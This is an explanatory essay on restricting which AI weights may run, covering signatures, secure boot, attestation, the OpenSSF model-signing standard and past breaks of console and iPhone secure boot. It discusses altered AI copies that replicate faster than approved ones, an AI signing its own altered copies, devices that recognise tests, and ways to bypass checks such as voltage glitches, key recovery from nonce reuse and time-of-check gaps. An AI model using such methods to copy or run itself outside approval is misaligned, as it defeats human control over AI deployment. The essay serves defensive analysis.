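# Signed weights and trusted hardware as a way to control which AI copies may run

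## What it would take to let only approved weights run

Signed weights and trusted hardware are a proposed way of controlling which copies of an AI may run. A trained neural network consists of numbers called weights, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the AI. A large model has many billions of weights, but they are stored in ordinary files that are easy to copy. Each running copy is called an instance. Under the proposal, all instances would come from one approved version, the master weights, and machines would run nothing else.

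Copy authority is the power to decide which weights anyone may copy and run. An unauthorized copy is an instance running weights that the holder of copy authority has not approved. Nobody has built a system that prevents unauthorized copies everywhere, but phones, game consoles and cloud servers already use the parts of such a system for narrower purposes.

### Why restrict copying at all

Weights are easy to alter. Fine-tuning, or further training on additional data, produces a slightly different file that is just as easy to copy. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced this kind of descent among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models. One IBM language model had 146 recorded derivatives over five generations. Traits also drifted in consistent directions. Licenses tended to become more permissive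 in later generations, at times departing from the parent model's terms, which is roughly what one would expect when no machine enforces them. The researchers relied on descriptions and metadata and did not examine the weights, so their result concerns labels more than behavior, and human developers chose what to copy.

The case for master weights also rests on the possibility that AIs will do the copying. Suppose one altered instance appears among a million approved ones, and that in each round the approved instances double while the altered ones triple. The ratio of altered to approved then grows by half every round, and after 35 rounds the altered copies are in the majority. This can happen with any alteration that raises the rate of copying and carries over into the next copy, even if it is neither useful nor malicious. Real populations run into limits on hardware, and evolutionary models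 are needed to say how many unauthorized copies one could tolerate, but altered copies that spread faster will clearly tend to increase their share.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, object to leaving matters to this process because it would override the values of existing governments and electorates in favor of "whatever is most reproductively fit in the very short run." More immediately, they argue that if someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, one-person-one-vote stops working unless society regulates the creation of such minds. They add that a universal basic income would need limits on reproduction almost at once.

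Master weights would work like an animal's germline, the line of cells that produces eggs and sperm. Most cells in the body can divide, but only the germline passes genes to offspring. A skin cell that mutates and divides too fast may kill the animal, but its mutation normally dies with the body. Similarly, an instance could learn, drift or go wrong while running, and the next instance would still start from the approved file. The separation is not perfect even in animals. A facial cancer of Tasmanian devils spreads through bites and has outlived the animal in which it arose.

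### Hashes, keys and signatures

To accept only the master weights, a machine must be able to recognize them. It can do so with a hash function, which condenses a file of any size into a short string, 256 bits long in the widely used SHA-256. Without a hash, every machine would need a reference copy of the whole file, and comparing the two would be slow. The function takes the file block by block, mixes each block into a running state, and outputs the final state. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash.

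The machine also needs to know that the hash belongs to an approved file. A key pair makes this possible. It consists of two mathematically related numbers, one private and one public. Deriving the public key from the private key is easy, but deriving the private key from the public one is infeasible in practice. As a result, only the holder of the private key can generate a signature, and anyone with the public key can verify it, according to NIST, the US standards agency.

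To sign the master weights, the holder of copy authority computes their hash and feeds it, together with the private signing key, into a signing algorithm. The output is the signature, a short value that travels with the file. A machine that receives the file computes the hash afresh and runs a verification algorithm on the hash, the signature and the public key. The rule for loading weights is then

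$$\text{load } W \text{ only if } \mathrm{Verify}(pk, \mathrm{Hash}(W), \sigma) \text{ succeeds,}$$

where $W$ is the file of weights, $pk$ the public key and $\sigma$ the signature. Verification succeeds only if someone with the matching private key signed exactly this hash. Anyone who alters $W$ afterward would have to produce a new signature, and without the private key they cannot.

Cryptography supplies the function $\mathrm{Verify}$. It does not supply the words "only if", which describe what a machine does with the answer.

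### Machines that act on the answer

The program that performs the check might be a fake that always returns "valid", or somebody might have replaced the stored public key with their own. A second program could check the first, but it would need checking too. This chain of checks ends at a root of trust, a component that everyone assumes behaves correctly. It is typically a small piece of code that the manufacturer writes permanently into the chip, along with a public key or its hash. *RFC 9334*, a 2023 Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, applies the term to components that somebody has to vouch for because the system generates no evidence about them.

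Secure boot extends trust from that component to the software that runs after it. When the power comes on, the permanent code checks the signature on the bootloader, the small program that starts the operating system, and runs it only if the signature is valid. The bootloader then checks the core of the operating system, which checks the programs it starts. For AI, the last program checked would apply the loading rule to every file of weights. If any step skips its check, the software it starts can load any weights, approved or not.

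All this happens inside one machine, where a distant party cannot see it, so remote attestation gives that party a report. In the scheme that Birkholz and colleagues describe, each layer of the machine measures the next layer before starting it, usually by taking its hash, and the hardware signs the measurements with a key the manufacturer installed. A verifier compares the measurements with known-good values and confirms that the manufacturer vouches for the key. Whoever relies on the machine then acts on the verifier's result. In one of their examples, a company's server releases a machine-learning model, or the key to decrypt it, only after the device that will run it has passed attestation.

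The protected part of such a device is usually a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of the processor that keeps programs and data isolated even from the machine's operator. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) describes such a design for small devices. An ordinary application places the encrypted model in shared memory, and a program inside the TEE verifies the signature, decrypts the model and runs it. The loading rule is therefore quite practical if the machine's maker wants to include it.

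### Authenticity and exclusivity

Chen, Moody and colleagues (2023) write in *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, the current US federal standard, that a signature reveals unauthorized changes to data, authenticates the signer, and gives third parties evidence of both. These are forms of authenticity, which help someone check whether a file is the approved one. Controlling a population of AIs requires exclusivity, meaning that no machine anywhere runs unapproved weights, and a signature cannot achieve that by itself.

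A thief could copy the master file out of a data center and onto a server that runs ordinary software. As long as the file is unaltered, its signature remains valid and would pass the check on any machine. If the thief then fine-tunes the model, the signature no longer matches, and a machine that checked it would reject the file. But the thief's server does not check signatures, so the altered AI runs even though the signature scheme has worked as designed.

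One approach is to make stolen weights unusable. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes three ways of binding weights to hardware: encrypting them so that only a verified trusted execution environment (TEE) can decrypt them, making correct execution depend on tiny physical differences between chips, and building the weights permanently into the silicon. Encryption protects the weights only while the decrypted version stays inside the TEE. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) makes the same point about hardware protection in general and proposes a lock within the model itself, a block of neurons that serves as a key. Without that block, the model performs no better than guessing. Such locks have a mixed record. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026), an Oak Ridge National Laboratory review of how to protect AI on devices in the field, cites an attack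 on one earlier scheme that recovered key information from the locked weights and the model's answers, without reading the key from the device.

Even perfect locks would only keep the master weights on approved machines. They would not stop someone from training a different model from scratch, or downloading one that its developer has published, and running it. Preventing that would require machines that run only the master weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the spread of risks from released weights as irreversible and the safeguards on such models as relatively easy to remove. Theft is also irreversible, because revoking a device can cut it off from future updates and keys but, as Oesch and colleagues point out, cannot recall weights that someone has already extracted.

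### Five conditions

Exclusivity thus depends on the world's hardware and on the people or AIs who make it, run it and sign for it. Five conditions have to hold together:

1. Every machine capable of running the AI performs the check.
2. Nobody can make a machine skip the check.
3. The signing key signs only what it should.
4. The hardware is what its designers specified.
5. What runs stays what the key signed.

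An old laptop is enough to break condition 1 if the AI is small enough to run on it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that people already run small models on personal laptops, and that monitoring the use of a model is hard because it has to cover every instance. The number of capable machines also grows as software improves. Scher and Thiergart used an estimate in 2024 that a training run that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later. More efficient methods also reduce the computing power needed to run models. Some techniques for monitoring what runs on hardware require specialized equipment, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and most older machines will lack it.

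Bostrom and Shulman hold that society must be able to govern any hardware that could house digital minds, including privately owned computers. Scher and Thiergart suggest the narrower approach of keeping a dangerous model's weights inside a few very secure data centers and watching those centers closely. This would make it much easier to control where that model runs, but it would do little to control a rival model of similar ability whose weights were never kept there.

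Condition 2 can fail even on a machine that runs the check. At some point the processor reaches an instruction that amounts to "if the signature is invalid, stop." A brief disturbance in the supply voltage at that moment can make the processor skip the instruction and load the weights. An attacker does not always need physical access to cause such a fault. Oesch and colleagues recall two attacks, CLKSCREW and Plundervolt, that defeated Arm's and Intel's TEEs respectively by misusing the processors' own power-management controls. They caution that these were results on specific implementations. The attacks therefore do not show that every TEE can be broken, but they do show that a TEE isolated from other software can still be vulnerable to physical faults.

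*AI Security Priorities* (2026) judges that today's TEEs were not built for sustained attack by highly capable adversaries. It proposes a secure weight module, a sealed unit that stores the weights, performs all computation on them, and has only a minimal interface to the outside. This might be more secure, because removing the general-purpose software removes many of the places where an attacker could interfere. But the module is still a proposal, and its main purpose is to prevent weights from leaving it. A version meant to stop unapproved weights from running would have to be the only kind of hardware on which an AI could run, which leads back to condition 1.

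For condition 3, suppose an engineer slips an altered file into the release queue and the signing service signs it. Every properly working machine then accepts the file, and the better the enforcement, the more uniformly the alteration spreads. A thief who steals the signing key could sign an altered file without using the queue. According to Oesch and colleagues, the remaining weakness of authenticated start-up and updates is that an approved file may itself be malicious. Checking a file's origin cannot detect this, so the main defense is to test behavior, for instance by sending devices questions with known answers. However, a finite set of questions may miss the one input that triggers the hidden behavior, and a compromised device may recognize the test and answer correctly.

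Condition 4 concerns the root of trust, which by definition nothing else checks. A factory could add a few transistors that make the verification circuit also report success whenever a file begins with a certain secret pattern. The chip would pass ordinary tests because no tester knows the pattern. Attestation would not expose the change either. In the architecture of Birkholz and colleagues, the verifier trusts the manufacturer to vouch for the device, so a report from the altered chip would still carry a valid endorsement. Scher and Thiergart say that a data center rival states could both trust would require confidence that none of the many firms in the supply chain had planted a weakness, and they think this might take years of collaboration. Open-source processors offer some precedent but perform far below leading AI chips. An AI civilization that designed its own chips and ran its own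 factories would itself be the manufacturer vouching for them.

The last condition is that the weights must remain the approved ones while the AI runs. A machine might verify the weights in the morning and start the AI, which then trains on the day's work, so that by evening the weights in memory are ones nobody signed. Continual fine-tuning, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as a method for updating models by repeatedly fine-tuning earlier versions, could cause this without any attacker. An attacker could also alter the weights. *Tessera* (2026) describes a design for feeding encrypted weights to an AI chip at close to full speed. It acknowledges that someone who can physically write to the memory can flip bits of the encrypted data and so corrupt the decrypted weights without setting off an alarm. It sketches a remedy in which the hardware would check authentication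 tags as it reads the weights and halt on a mismatch.

More frequent measurement narrows the gap without closing it. Even a trustworthy measurement is a snapshot, as Oesch and colleagues put it, and finding the right model in storage does not prove that a later computation used it. There is a subtler difficulty as well: a hash identifies a particular file, and the same AI can exist as many files. Take a layer that computes $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ax + b)$, where ReLU replaces negative values with zero, followed by a layer that computes $z = Vh + c$. Reorder the neurons with a permutation matrix $P$, rescale them with a positive diagonal matrix $D$, and set

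$$A' = DPA, \qquad b' = DPb, \qquad V' = VP^{\mathsf{T}}D^{-1}.$$

The new first layer outputs $DPh$, the new second layer undoes the change exactly, and $z$ is the same as before for every input, but the hash is different. Oesch and colleagues discuss reshuffling weights like this while a device is running, to hinder attackers who measure its power use. They note that simple hash checks would then fail constantly. Approval for such a device would have to cover the original weights and the code that transforms them.

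Approving the code is reasonable for a reshuffle that provably preserves behavior, but learning is meant to change behavior. A holder of copy authority who wants AIs to keep learning must therefore either discard what each instance has learned when that instance stops running, as in the germline arrangement, or approve a training process before anyone has seen its results.

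## Model signing today: the OpenSSF standard and its use by Google and NVIDIA

AI developers already sign some of the models they publish, mainly to protect the people who download them. One company may train a model, another fine-tune it and a third build it into a product. Between these steps the files are usually stored on a model hub, a website for sharing models. An attacker who breaks in at any point can alter the weights, and Google points out that inspecting the weights will not reveal the change. Google, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer therefore developed a signing tool within the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. In June 2025 the foundation made the tool's file format a standard, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS).

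### From many files to one signature

A published model is usually a folder containing one or more files of weights, along with files for the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how the standard signs the whole folder as a unit. The signing program computes a hash of each file, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. It saves the result in a separate file, called a detached signature, so the model's own files don't change.

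Signing every file separately would be simpler, but an attacker could then combine the weights from one version with the tokenizer from another, and each file would pass verification. If the whole folder is signed as one block, a user who needs only part of the model must still download and verify all of it, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025). A manifest lets a program hash the files in parallel and check only those it will use. For extremely large files, *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), suggests also listing hashes of portions of a file.

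To verify a model, the program checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files on disk again, and compares each hash with the one listed in the manifest. The model passes only if all the hashes match.

### Keys that last ten minutes

OMS lets a developer sign with an ordinary long-lived key, but anyone who steals that key can keep signing until somebody notices. The tool's developers recommend Sigstore, an open-source signing service that uses a new key pair for each signature. The developer, or the program that runs the training, first proves its identity through an account with a provider such as GitHub or Google. Sigstore then issues a certificate, a signed statement that ties the new public key to that identity. The program signs the manifest and throws the private key away. The certificate expires after about ten minutes, according to *No, not RSA-2048* by the software security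 company Chainguard. *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw Chainguard reported in November 2026 that let someone with one stolen login token keep producing valid signatures indefinitely. Sigstore's maintainers fixed the flaw the same day.

Most people verify a model long after those ten minutes, so they need evidence that it was signed while the certificate was valid. A trusted timestamp can provide this evidence, and so can Sigstore's public log, which records the signature and the certificate. The developer publishes proof of the log entry with the model.

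A company can also search the log for signatures that someone else has made in its name. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* presents this as a protection against a rogue insider who releases a model as if the company had signed it. The protection is limited because the log does not prevent such signatures and helps only if somebody checks it. The signing tool's page on the Python Package Index (PyPI), *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, therefore tells signers to monitor the log for their own identity.

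### One altered weight

If an attacker changes a single weight in a signed model from 0.12 to 0.13, the file's hash no longer matches the manifest and verification fails. In a Red Hat demonstration, the user signs one of IBM's Granite models, deletes its configuration file, and gets a "signature mismatch" error.

The attacker could put the new hash into the manifest so that the files match it, but the existing signature would no longer match the manifest. If the attacker then signed the new manifest using their own Sigstore account, every cryptographic check would succeed, and a user who accepted any valid signature would accept the altered model. The attack still fails if the user has told the program whose signature to expect. IBM, for example, tells users to require a particular IBM address, and the attacker's certificate would contain a different one.

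However, the attacker could use IBM's login token to obtain a certificate in IBM's name. Software registries have the same weakness, because a release uploaded with a stolen token gets the same registry signature as a genuine one (Nesbitt, 2026, *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*). Linux distributions such as Debian do somewhat better because they build programs themselves from source code that vetted contributors upload. A model hub could do the same only by repeating the training, which would be very expensive and might well produce slightly different weights.

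The attacker could also alter the weight before anyone signs the file. CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and again at publication, because an insider could tamper with it in between. NVIDIA signs just before publication, so that signature alone would not reveal an earlier change. The remaining opportunity comes after the user's machine has checked the file but before it runs the model. Frequent checks would shorten that interval, but only if a very large model can be checked quickly.

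### Hash trees

An ordinary hash function works through a file in order, so it cannot process the thousandth block before it has finished the 999th. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, removes this dependence. It divides the file into blocks $b_1, b_2, \dots$ and hashes each one separately, then hashes the results in pairs:

$$h_i = H(b_i), \qquad h_{12} = H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2), \qquad h_{34} = H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4),$$

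where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining two strings end to end. Pairing continues until one hash remains, the root, and the developer signs that. Because the blocks do not depend on one another, thousands of processing units can hash them at once.

A machine can also use the tree to check part of a file. With four blocks, the root is $H(h_{12} \,\|\, h_{34})$. To check block 3, the machine hashes it, combines the result with $h_4$, combines that with $h_{12}$, and compares the outcome with the signed root. It needs two extra hashes and none of the other blocks. A 100 GB file divided into blocks of 8,192 bytes has about 12 million blocks but only 24 levels of pairing, so 24 hashes, or 768 bytes with SHA-256, are enough to check any one block.

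Changing a weight changes the hash of its block and every hash on the path up to the root. Someone who makes a legitimate change therefore has to recompute only those hashes, but the new root needs a new signature.

### The gap between checking and running

Estimates of how long it takes to check a large model differ widely. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, say that an ordinary processor (CPU) can need several minutes to hash a typical 100 GB model. Elsewhere they estimate 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 GB each, or 36 to 72 seconds per 100 GB. An older description of Sigstore's tool lists 1.8 seconds for verifying a 14 GB model, which would be about 13 seconds for 100 GB at the same rate. The delay seems to depend heavily on the hash function and on how much of the work runs in parallel.

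Spoczynski and Melara, who work at Intel, are also concerned that the weights could change after the check. The CPU verifies the weights, and the machine then copies them to the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the AI. Someone who can write to the GPU's memory or interfere with the connection could change the weights before the GPU uses them, which is called a time-of-check to time-of-use attack. Slow checks increase the risk, because operators are tempted to store a "valid" result and reuse it later, when the weights may have changed.

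The paper proposes hashing the weights on the GPU, which would hash blocks in parallel and build a hash tree. If a model is too large for the GPU's memory, the GPU would hash it a chunk at a time. Eventually, all of this would happen inside a trusted execution environment that covers both the CPU and the GPU, where the model would be both checked and run. Today's hardware provides the faster hashing, but the paper lists hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification as benefits of a future Intel technology.

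According to the paper, its method cuts verification of a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds, but the paper gives no measured times and its "Performance Results" section is empty. Seconds are plausible, since moving the weights to the GPU at 32 GB per second, the paper's figure for the connection, would take about three seconds, not counting hashing. In the example code, the loader reads the file from disk twice, first to hash it and then to load the model. An attacker could replace the file between the two reads, which is the kind of gap the design is meant to remove.

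Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, measured a related system that hashes models after they reach the GPU's memory. Machine-learning software tends to scatter a model's layers across that memory, so their fastest design uses a table of addresses to hash each layer where it is. For GPT2-XL, an older language model of 8.6 GB, this required 54 MB of extra memory, whereas first copying the layers into one continuous block required another 8.6 GB. Hashing the same model on a CPU took up to 26 seconds, depending on the algorithm.

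The fastest GPU design tested was 11 to 269 times faster than the CPU. The 269-fold gain was for SHA-3, a newer hash function. For SHA-256, which many CPUs have special instructions to compute, the gain on the same GPU was at most about 30-fold. The CPU was also hashing sequentially, so some of the improvement may come from hashing in a tree rather than from the GPU. Even the smaller gains would make it practical to check a model every time it loads.

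Gan and Ghodsi assume that the attacker acts before the weights reach the GPU and that the user's own machine is honest. Their check therefore does not cover later changes to the weights in GPU memory, which is the problem behind condition 5. Spoczynski and Melara give an example in which the system rechecks a running model every 30 seconds, which still leaves gaps between checks.

### Who signs and who checks

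NVIDIA has gone furthest in adopting model signing. According to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its online catalog, since March 2025, and marks each one with a "Signed" badge. To verify a model, a user downloads it, its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then runs the open-source tool. This protects a first-time user against tampering during download or on their own disk, but because all three come from NGC, it doesn't protect against someone who controls the service and can replace them all.

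Google has tried a more automatic approach with Kaggle, its hub for data scientists. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle signs a model with the uploader's identity when it is uploaded, then verifies the signature and displays the result. IBM signs its Granite models but still calls the feature experimental.

Hugging Face has used a different signing system, based on git, a program for tracking changes to files. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that the site did not make its users' public keys available, so the researchers had to rely on Hugging Face's own check of each signature. Signing is also uncommon among ordinary programmers. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found correct signatures on 9.65% of a sample of almost 400,000 changes submitted to GitHub projects.

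When most model files are unsigned, an attacker can alter a signed model and delete its signature. The altered model then looks like any other unsigned model, so only users who require a signature will reject it. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* acknowledges that the signing tools leave enforcement to whoever deploys the model, and it introduces an add-on for Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers. The add-on checks the model's signature before a program starts and blocks the program if the check fails.

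This is close to the loading rule that copy authority requires, but the add-on acts only on programs that carry a particular label when Kubernetes creates them. Anyone who can start a program without the label can run an unsigned model. Relying on a label is reasonable for an early version of a tool that helps operators protect themselves. But an operator who wants to run an unauthorized copy can leave the label off, and condition 1 then fails without any attack on the cryptography.

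Kalu, Tran and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Longitudinal Study of Usability in Identity-Based Software Signing* that tools which are hard to use can also lead people to skip verification.

### What the standard was built for

Most of this is not a fair criticism of OMS, which its developers designed for people who want to know that they have the right model. In *Signing is for the bad days*, Nesbitt (2026) explains what a signature adds for programmers whose software already compares hashes. A stored hash can show that a file has not changed since they first recorded the hash, but not that it was the right file to begin with. Users see the benefit of signing only when someone breaks into a server and swaps a file, and their program refuses to install it.

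Signing most clearly helps protect against compromised model hubs. CoSAI explains that if a hub alters a model, a user who verifies the developer's signature will detect the change. Google says that signing during training and verifying before every use would prevent tampering at most of the points it identifies, provided the training infrastructure is not compromised. Insiders can also tamper with models. Gan and Ghodsi cite an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, who sabotaged the company's internal models. Regular signature checks could catch a change to a finished model, but they would not help if the intern had interfered with training before the model was signed.

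CoSAI also states that a signature does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. A developer can attach test results to the signed record so that nobody else can alter them unnoticed, but signing does not improve the tests themselves. A signature also does not limit the number of copies, since every copy of a signed file passes verification. Restricting where copies run requires encryption tied to approved hardware, as in the standard described in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026).

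### Deciding what to sign

CoSAI's rules require developers to produce a new signature after fine-tuning or quantizing a model. Quantizing means storing the weights less precisely so that they take up less memory. It may hardly affect the model's answers, but it changes the files throughout. The verification program rejects both a quantized copy and a malicious fine-tune because neither matches the signed manifest, and it cannot distinguish the harmless change from the malicious one.

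Someone must therefore decide which versions to sign, and if signatures were enforced everywhere, these decisions would determine which AIs could run. The IBM model in the study by Laufer and colleagues has 146 recorded derivatives, and each one that anyone wanted to run would need a separate decision. Spoczynski and Melara expect a single large deployment to include thousands of fine-tuned variants, along with compressed and regional versions.

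Hash trees can make the review easier. Sentry can record a hash for each layer, which would let a reviewer confirm that a fine-tune had changed only the last two layers, for example. The reviewer would still have to find out what those two layers do.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune a model, leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones, often in a separate file. If the machine verifies only the original weights, it reports success and then runs an AI that behaves differently from the original. Spoczynski and Melara conclude that verification has to cover both the original and the added weights and bind them together. For copy authority, approval should therefore apply to the complete combination that runs.

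The supply-chain defenders and a holder of copy authority would want different signing policies. The defenders want every model to be signed, preferably without effort. Sigstore's developers imagine software that signs a model in the background when a programmer saves it, much as Kaggle's prototype does at upload. This is sensible if the aim is to trace a bad model to its source, and CoSAI lets users decide which signers to trust. But such a signature records who produced or uploaded the model, not whether anyone judged that it should run. If a machine accepted every valid signature, an altered AI with its own account could sign its altered copies and the machine would run them.

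A holder of copy authority would instead sign rarely, after review, and require machines to accept only its signature. The OMS format could already support this policy, since a user can tell the verification program which signer's identity to require. On an ordinary computer, though, the owner chooses that identity and can change it at any time.

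## Game consoles and phones: devices built to refuse unsigned software

On game consoles and phones, the maker rather than the owner decides which software can run. The maker builds its public key into the chip, and the device starts only software the maker has signed. Hundreds of millions of people own such a device, so this is the largest attempt so far to limit customers' machines to approved software.

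Console makers block unsigned software mainly for money. They often sell a console for less than it costs to build and make up the difference on games, so they lose money if owners play copied ones. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019) summarizes a talk by Tony Chen of Microsoft on the security of the Xbox One. The Xbox team treated the console's owner as the attacker, whereas security on an ordinary computer protects the owner from other people. They trusted only the main chip, because altering circuits that small is very expensive, and assumed that the owner could tamper with the memory, the disks and every connection between them. They aimed to make an attack cost more than ten games, or about $600, rather than to make attacks impossible.

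### From the first instruction to the app

An iPhone's root of trust is the code in its boot ROM, read-only memory written when the chip is made. According to Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices*, secure boot starts there and continues through the bootloader to the operating system, which accepts only signed apps. If an early check fails, the phone stops starting up, and its owner has to connect it to a computer to restore approved software.

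The Xbox One follows the same sequence but also limits each stage's use of secret keys. According to 3mdeb, each key is available only during the stage that needs it, and the most important one is available only to the boot ROM. A hacker who takes over a game therefore cannot read the keys used at start-up. The system files are read-only, and an update replaces them whole, so restarting the console returns it to a trusted state. An AI server built this way would discard any changes to the weights at each restart, much like the germline arrangement.

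### Blocking a return to old versions

A signature stays valid even after somebody finds a flaw in the signed software. Suppose version 5 of a console's system software has a flaw that the maker fixes in version 6. An owner could reinstall version 5, which still passes the signature check, and exploit the flaw.

Fuses can prevent this. A fuse here is a tiny link inside the chip that an electric current can change permanently. In a simple design, the chip applies the rule

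$$\text{start version } v \text{ only if its signature is valid and } v \ge f,$$

where $f$ is the number of blown fuses. After installing version 6, the device blows its sixth fuse. Version 5 then fails the second test, and since nobody can restore the fuse, it fails for good.

Without effective protection against reinstalling older software, a security fix may not last. *Console Hacking 2010*, a hacker conference talk by bushing, marcan and colleagues (2010), recounts that Sony fixed an early flaw in the PlayStation 3. But hackers extracted the keys to the console's service mode and used a leaked service program to go back to the vulnerable version.

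A holder of copy authority could use fuses to withdraw master weights that turned out to be dangerous. If the newer weights proved worse, it could sign the old ones again as version 7. The main limitation is that a machine blows the fuse only when it receives the update, so a machine that its operator keeps offline still accepts the withdrawn version.

### How long the locks lasted

| Device and release | Time until a public break | Kind of fault | Repairable after sale? | Consequence |
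|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 3, 2006 | 4 years | Reused random value in signatures | Not fully | Outsiders could sign software as Sony |
| Nintendo Switch, 2017 | About 1 year | Coding mistake in the boot ROM | No | Every console sold by then could run unsigned software |
| iPhone 4S to X, 2011–2017 | 2 to 8 years | Boot ROM flaw | No | Someone holding the phone could bypass its checks |
| iPhone XS to 11, 2018–2019 | 7 to 8 years | Hardware bug exposed during start-up | No | The same, for the next generation |
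| Xbox One, 2013 | 12 years | Voltage disturbances during start-up | No | Full control of the original model |
| PlayStation 5, 2020 | Under 6 years | Flaws in replaceable system software | Largely | Unsigned software on consoles without recent updates |

The times for iPhones refer only to the boot ROM, and all the times are upper limits, because somebody may have found a flaw earlier without disclosing it. They also depend on how many skilled people were trying. Bushing and colleagues listed about a dozen devices and found that hackers had usually wanted to run Linux or their own programs, with piracy following as a side effect. The first iPhone was hacked after 11 days. The PlayStation 3 lasted four years, but it originally let owners install Linux. Sony left that feature out of a slimmer model in 2009 and later removed it from older consoles. The group put the time at 12 months, counting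 from when Sony closed the system.

One of them wrote on Slashdot (2010) that ten months earlier people had known basically nothing about how the console worked. The PlayStation 3 therefore seems to have stayed secure as long as it did mostly because few people attacked it. An AI that many people wanted to alter, or that tried to copy itself, would not have that advantage.

### How Sony gave away its signing key

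Sony signed PlayStation 3 software with a standard scheme called ECDSA. The signer has a private key $k$ and picks a new secret random number $m$ for each signature. For a file with hash $e$, the signature is a pair of numbers, $R$ and $S$. The signer computes $R$ from $m$ in a way that nobody knows how to reverse, and then computes

$$S = \frac{e + kR}{m}.$$

Anyone who sees the signature knows $e$, $R$ and $S$, but this is one equation with two unknowns, $k$ and $m$. A second signature adds another equation and, if the signer has picked a new random number, another unknown. However, Sony used the same $m$ every time. That made $R$ the same every time as well, so the mistake was visible to anyone who compared two signatures. The two equations are

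$$S_1 = \frac{e_1 + kR}{m}, \qquad S_2 = \frac{e_2 + kR}{m}.$$

Subtracting the second from the first removes $k$, which leaves $m$ and then $k$ easy to find:

$$m = \frac{e_1 - e_2}{S_1 - S_2}, \qquad k = \frac{mS_1 - e_1}{R}.$$

For example, let the private key be $k = 7$, and suppose the signer uses $m = 5$ twice, with $R = 3$. Two files have hashes 14 and 4. Their signatures contain $S_1 = (14 + 21)/5 = 7$ and $S_2 = (4 + 21)/5 = 5$. An outsider who knows only the hashes and signatures computes $m = (14 - 4)/(7 - 5) = 5$ and then $k = (5 \times 7 - 14)/3 = 7$. To sign a new file with hash 9, the outsider computes $S = (9 + 21)/5 = 6$. The real signer would have produced the same pair, (3, 6), with the same $m$. Actual signatures use very large numbers and keep only remainders after division by a fixed prime, but the algebra is the same and a computer does it almost instantly.

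The console's check and the mathematics of the scheme both worked, but condition 3 failed because the signing software let anyone recover the key by subtraction. Sony could not simply switch to a new key. Bushing and colleagues list two of the console's earliest programs as impossible to update or revoke, and a console that rejected everything signed with the old key would have rejected its owner's existing games. Sony was better able to protect consoles it had not yet sold. In September 2026, PlayGround.ru's *Хакеры нашли ключ загрузчика PS3* reported that researchers had extracted another start-up key after almost 20 years, which might finally allow fully custom system software on the last models.

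An earlier attack on the PlayStation 3 did not need the key. It took over the operating system but left intact the hypervisor, a more privileged program underneath. The hypervisor did not check whether the code it allowed to run was trusted, so owners could play copied games. Similarly, a well-protected security module in an AI server would achieve little if weights could be loaded without it.

### Mistakes in code that nobody can change

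The Nintendo Switch's secure boot failed at its first step, the boot ROM. In April 2018 the security researcher Kate Temkin published a way to run unofficial software on the console by exploiting a flaw in that code, which The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018) called an unpatchable blunder. Nvidia, which made the chip, had introduced the flaw, and it affected other devices with the same family of chips. Nintendo had shipped about 15 million consoles, according to HotHardware's *Every Nintendo Switch Now Hackable Thanks To An Unpatchable NVIDIA Tegra Exploit*, and all of them had the flaw. At least one other group had found its own exploit.

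Engadget's *Hackers find an 'unpatchable' way to breach the Nintendo Switch* (2018) noted that Nintendo might still detect altered consoles and exclude them from online play, and that games had their own encryption. Excluding consoles works because their owners want something from Nintendo's servers, but a thief who already has an AI's weights may want nothing more from its developer.

Apple had the same problem in 2019, when a researcher known as axi0mX released checkm8, an attack on the boot ROM of every iPhone from the 4S to the X. It affected hundreds of millions of devices, according to MacRumors' *Checkm8 Exploit Opens Door to Unpatchable Jailbreak* (2019). Schneier on Security's *New Unpatchable iPhone Exploit Allows Jailbreaking* reports that an attacker had to have the phone in hand and repeat the attack every time it started, which limited the practical danger.

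The security company Trail of Bits urged journalists, activists and politicians to buy newer phones, and its *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019) listed the iPhone XS, XR and 11 models as safe from checkm8. In June 2026 another company, Paradigm Shift, published an unfixable flaw in those same models. MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* (2026) traces the flaw to the chip's USB controller, which an attacker can cause to write data where it should not. Chips from the A14 onward, which Apple introduced in 2020, are safe from this flaw because their boot ROM sets up a memory protection correctly. 9to5Mac reports that Paradigm Shift also advised moving to newer hardware.

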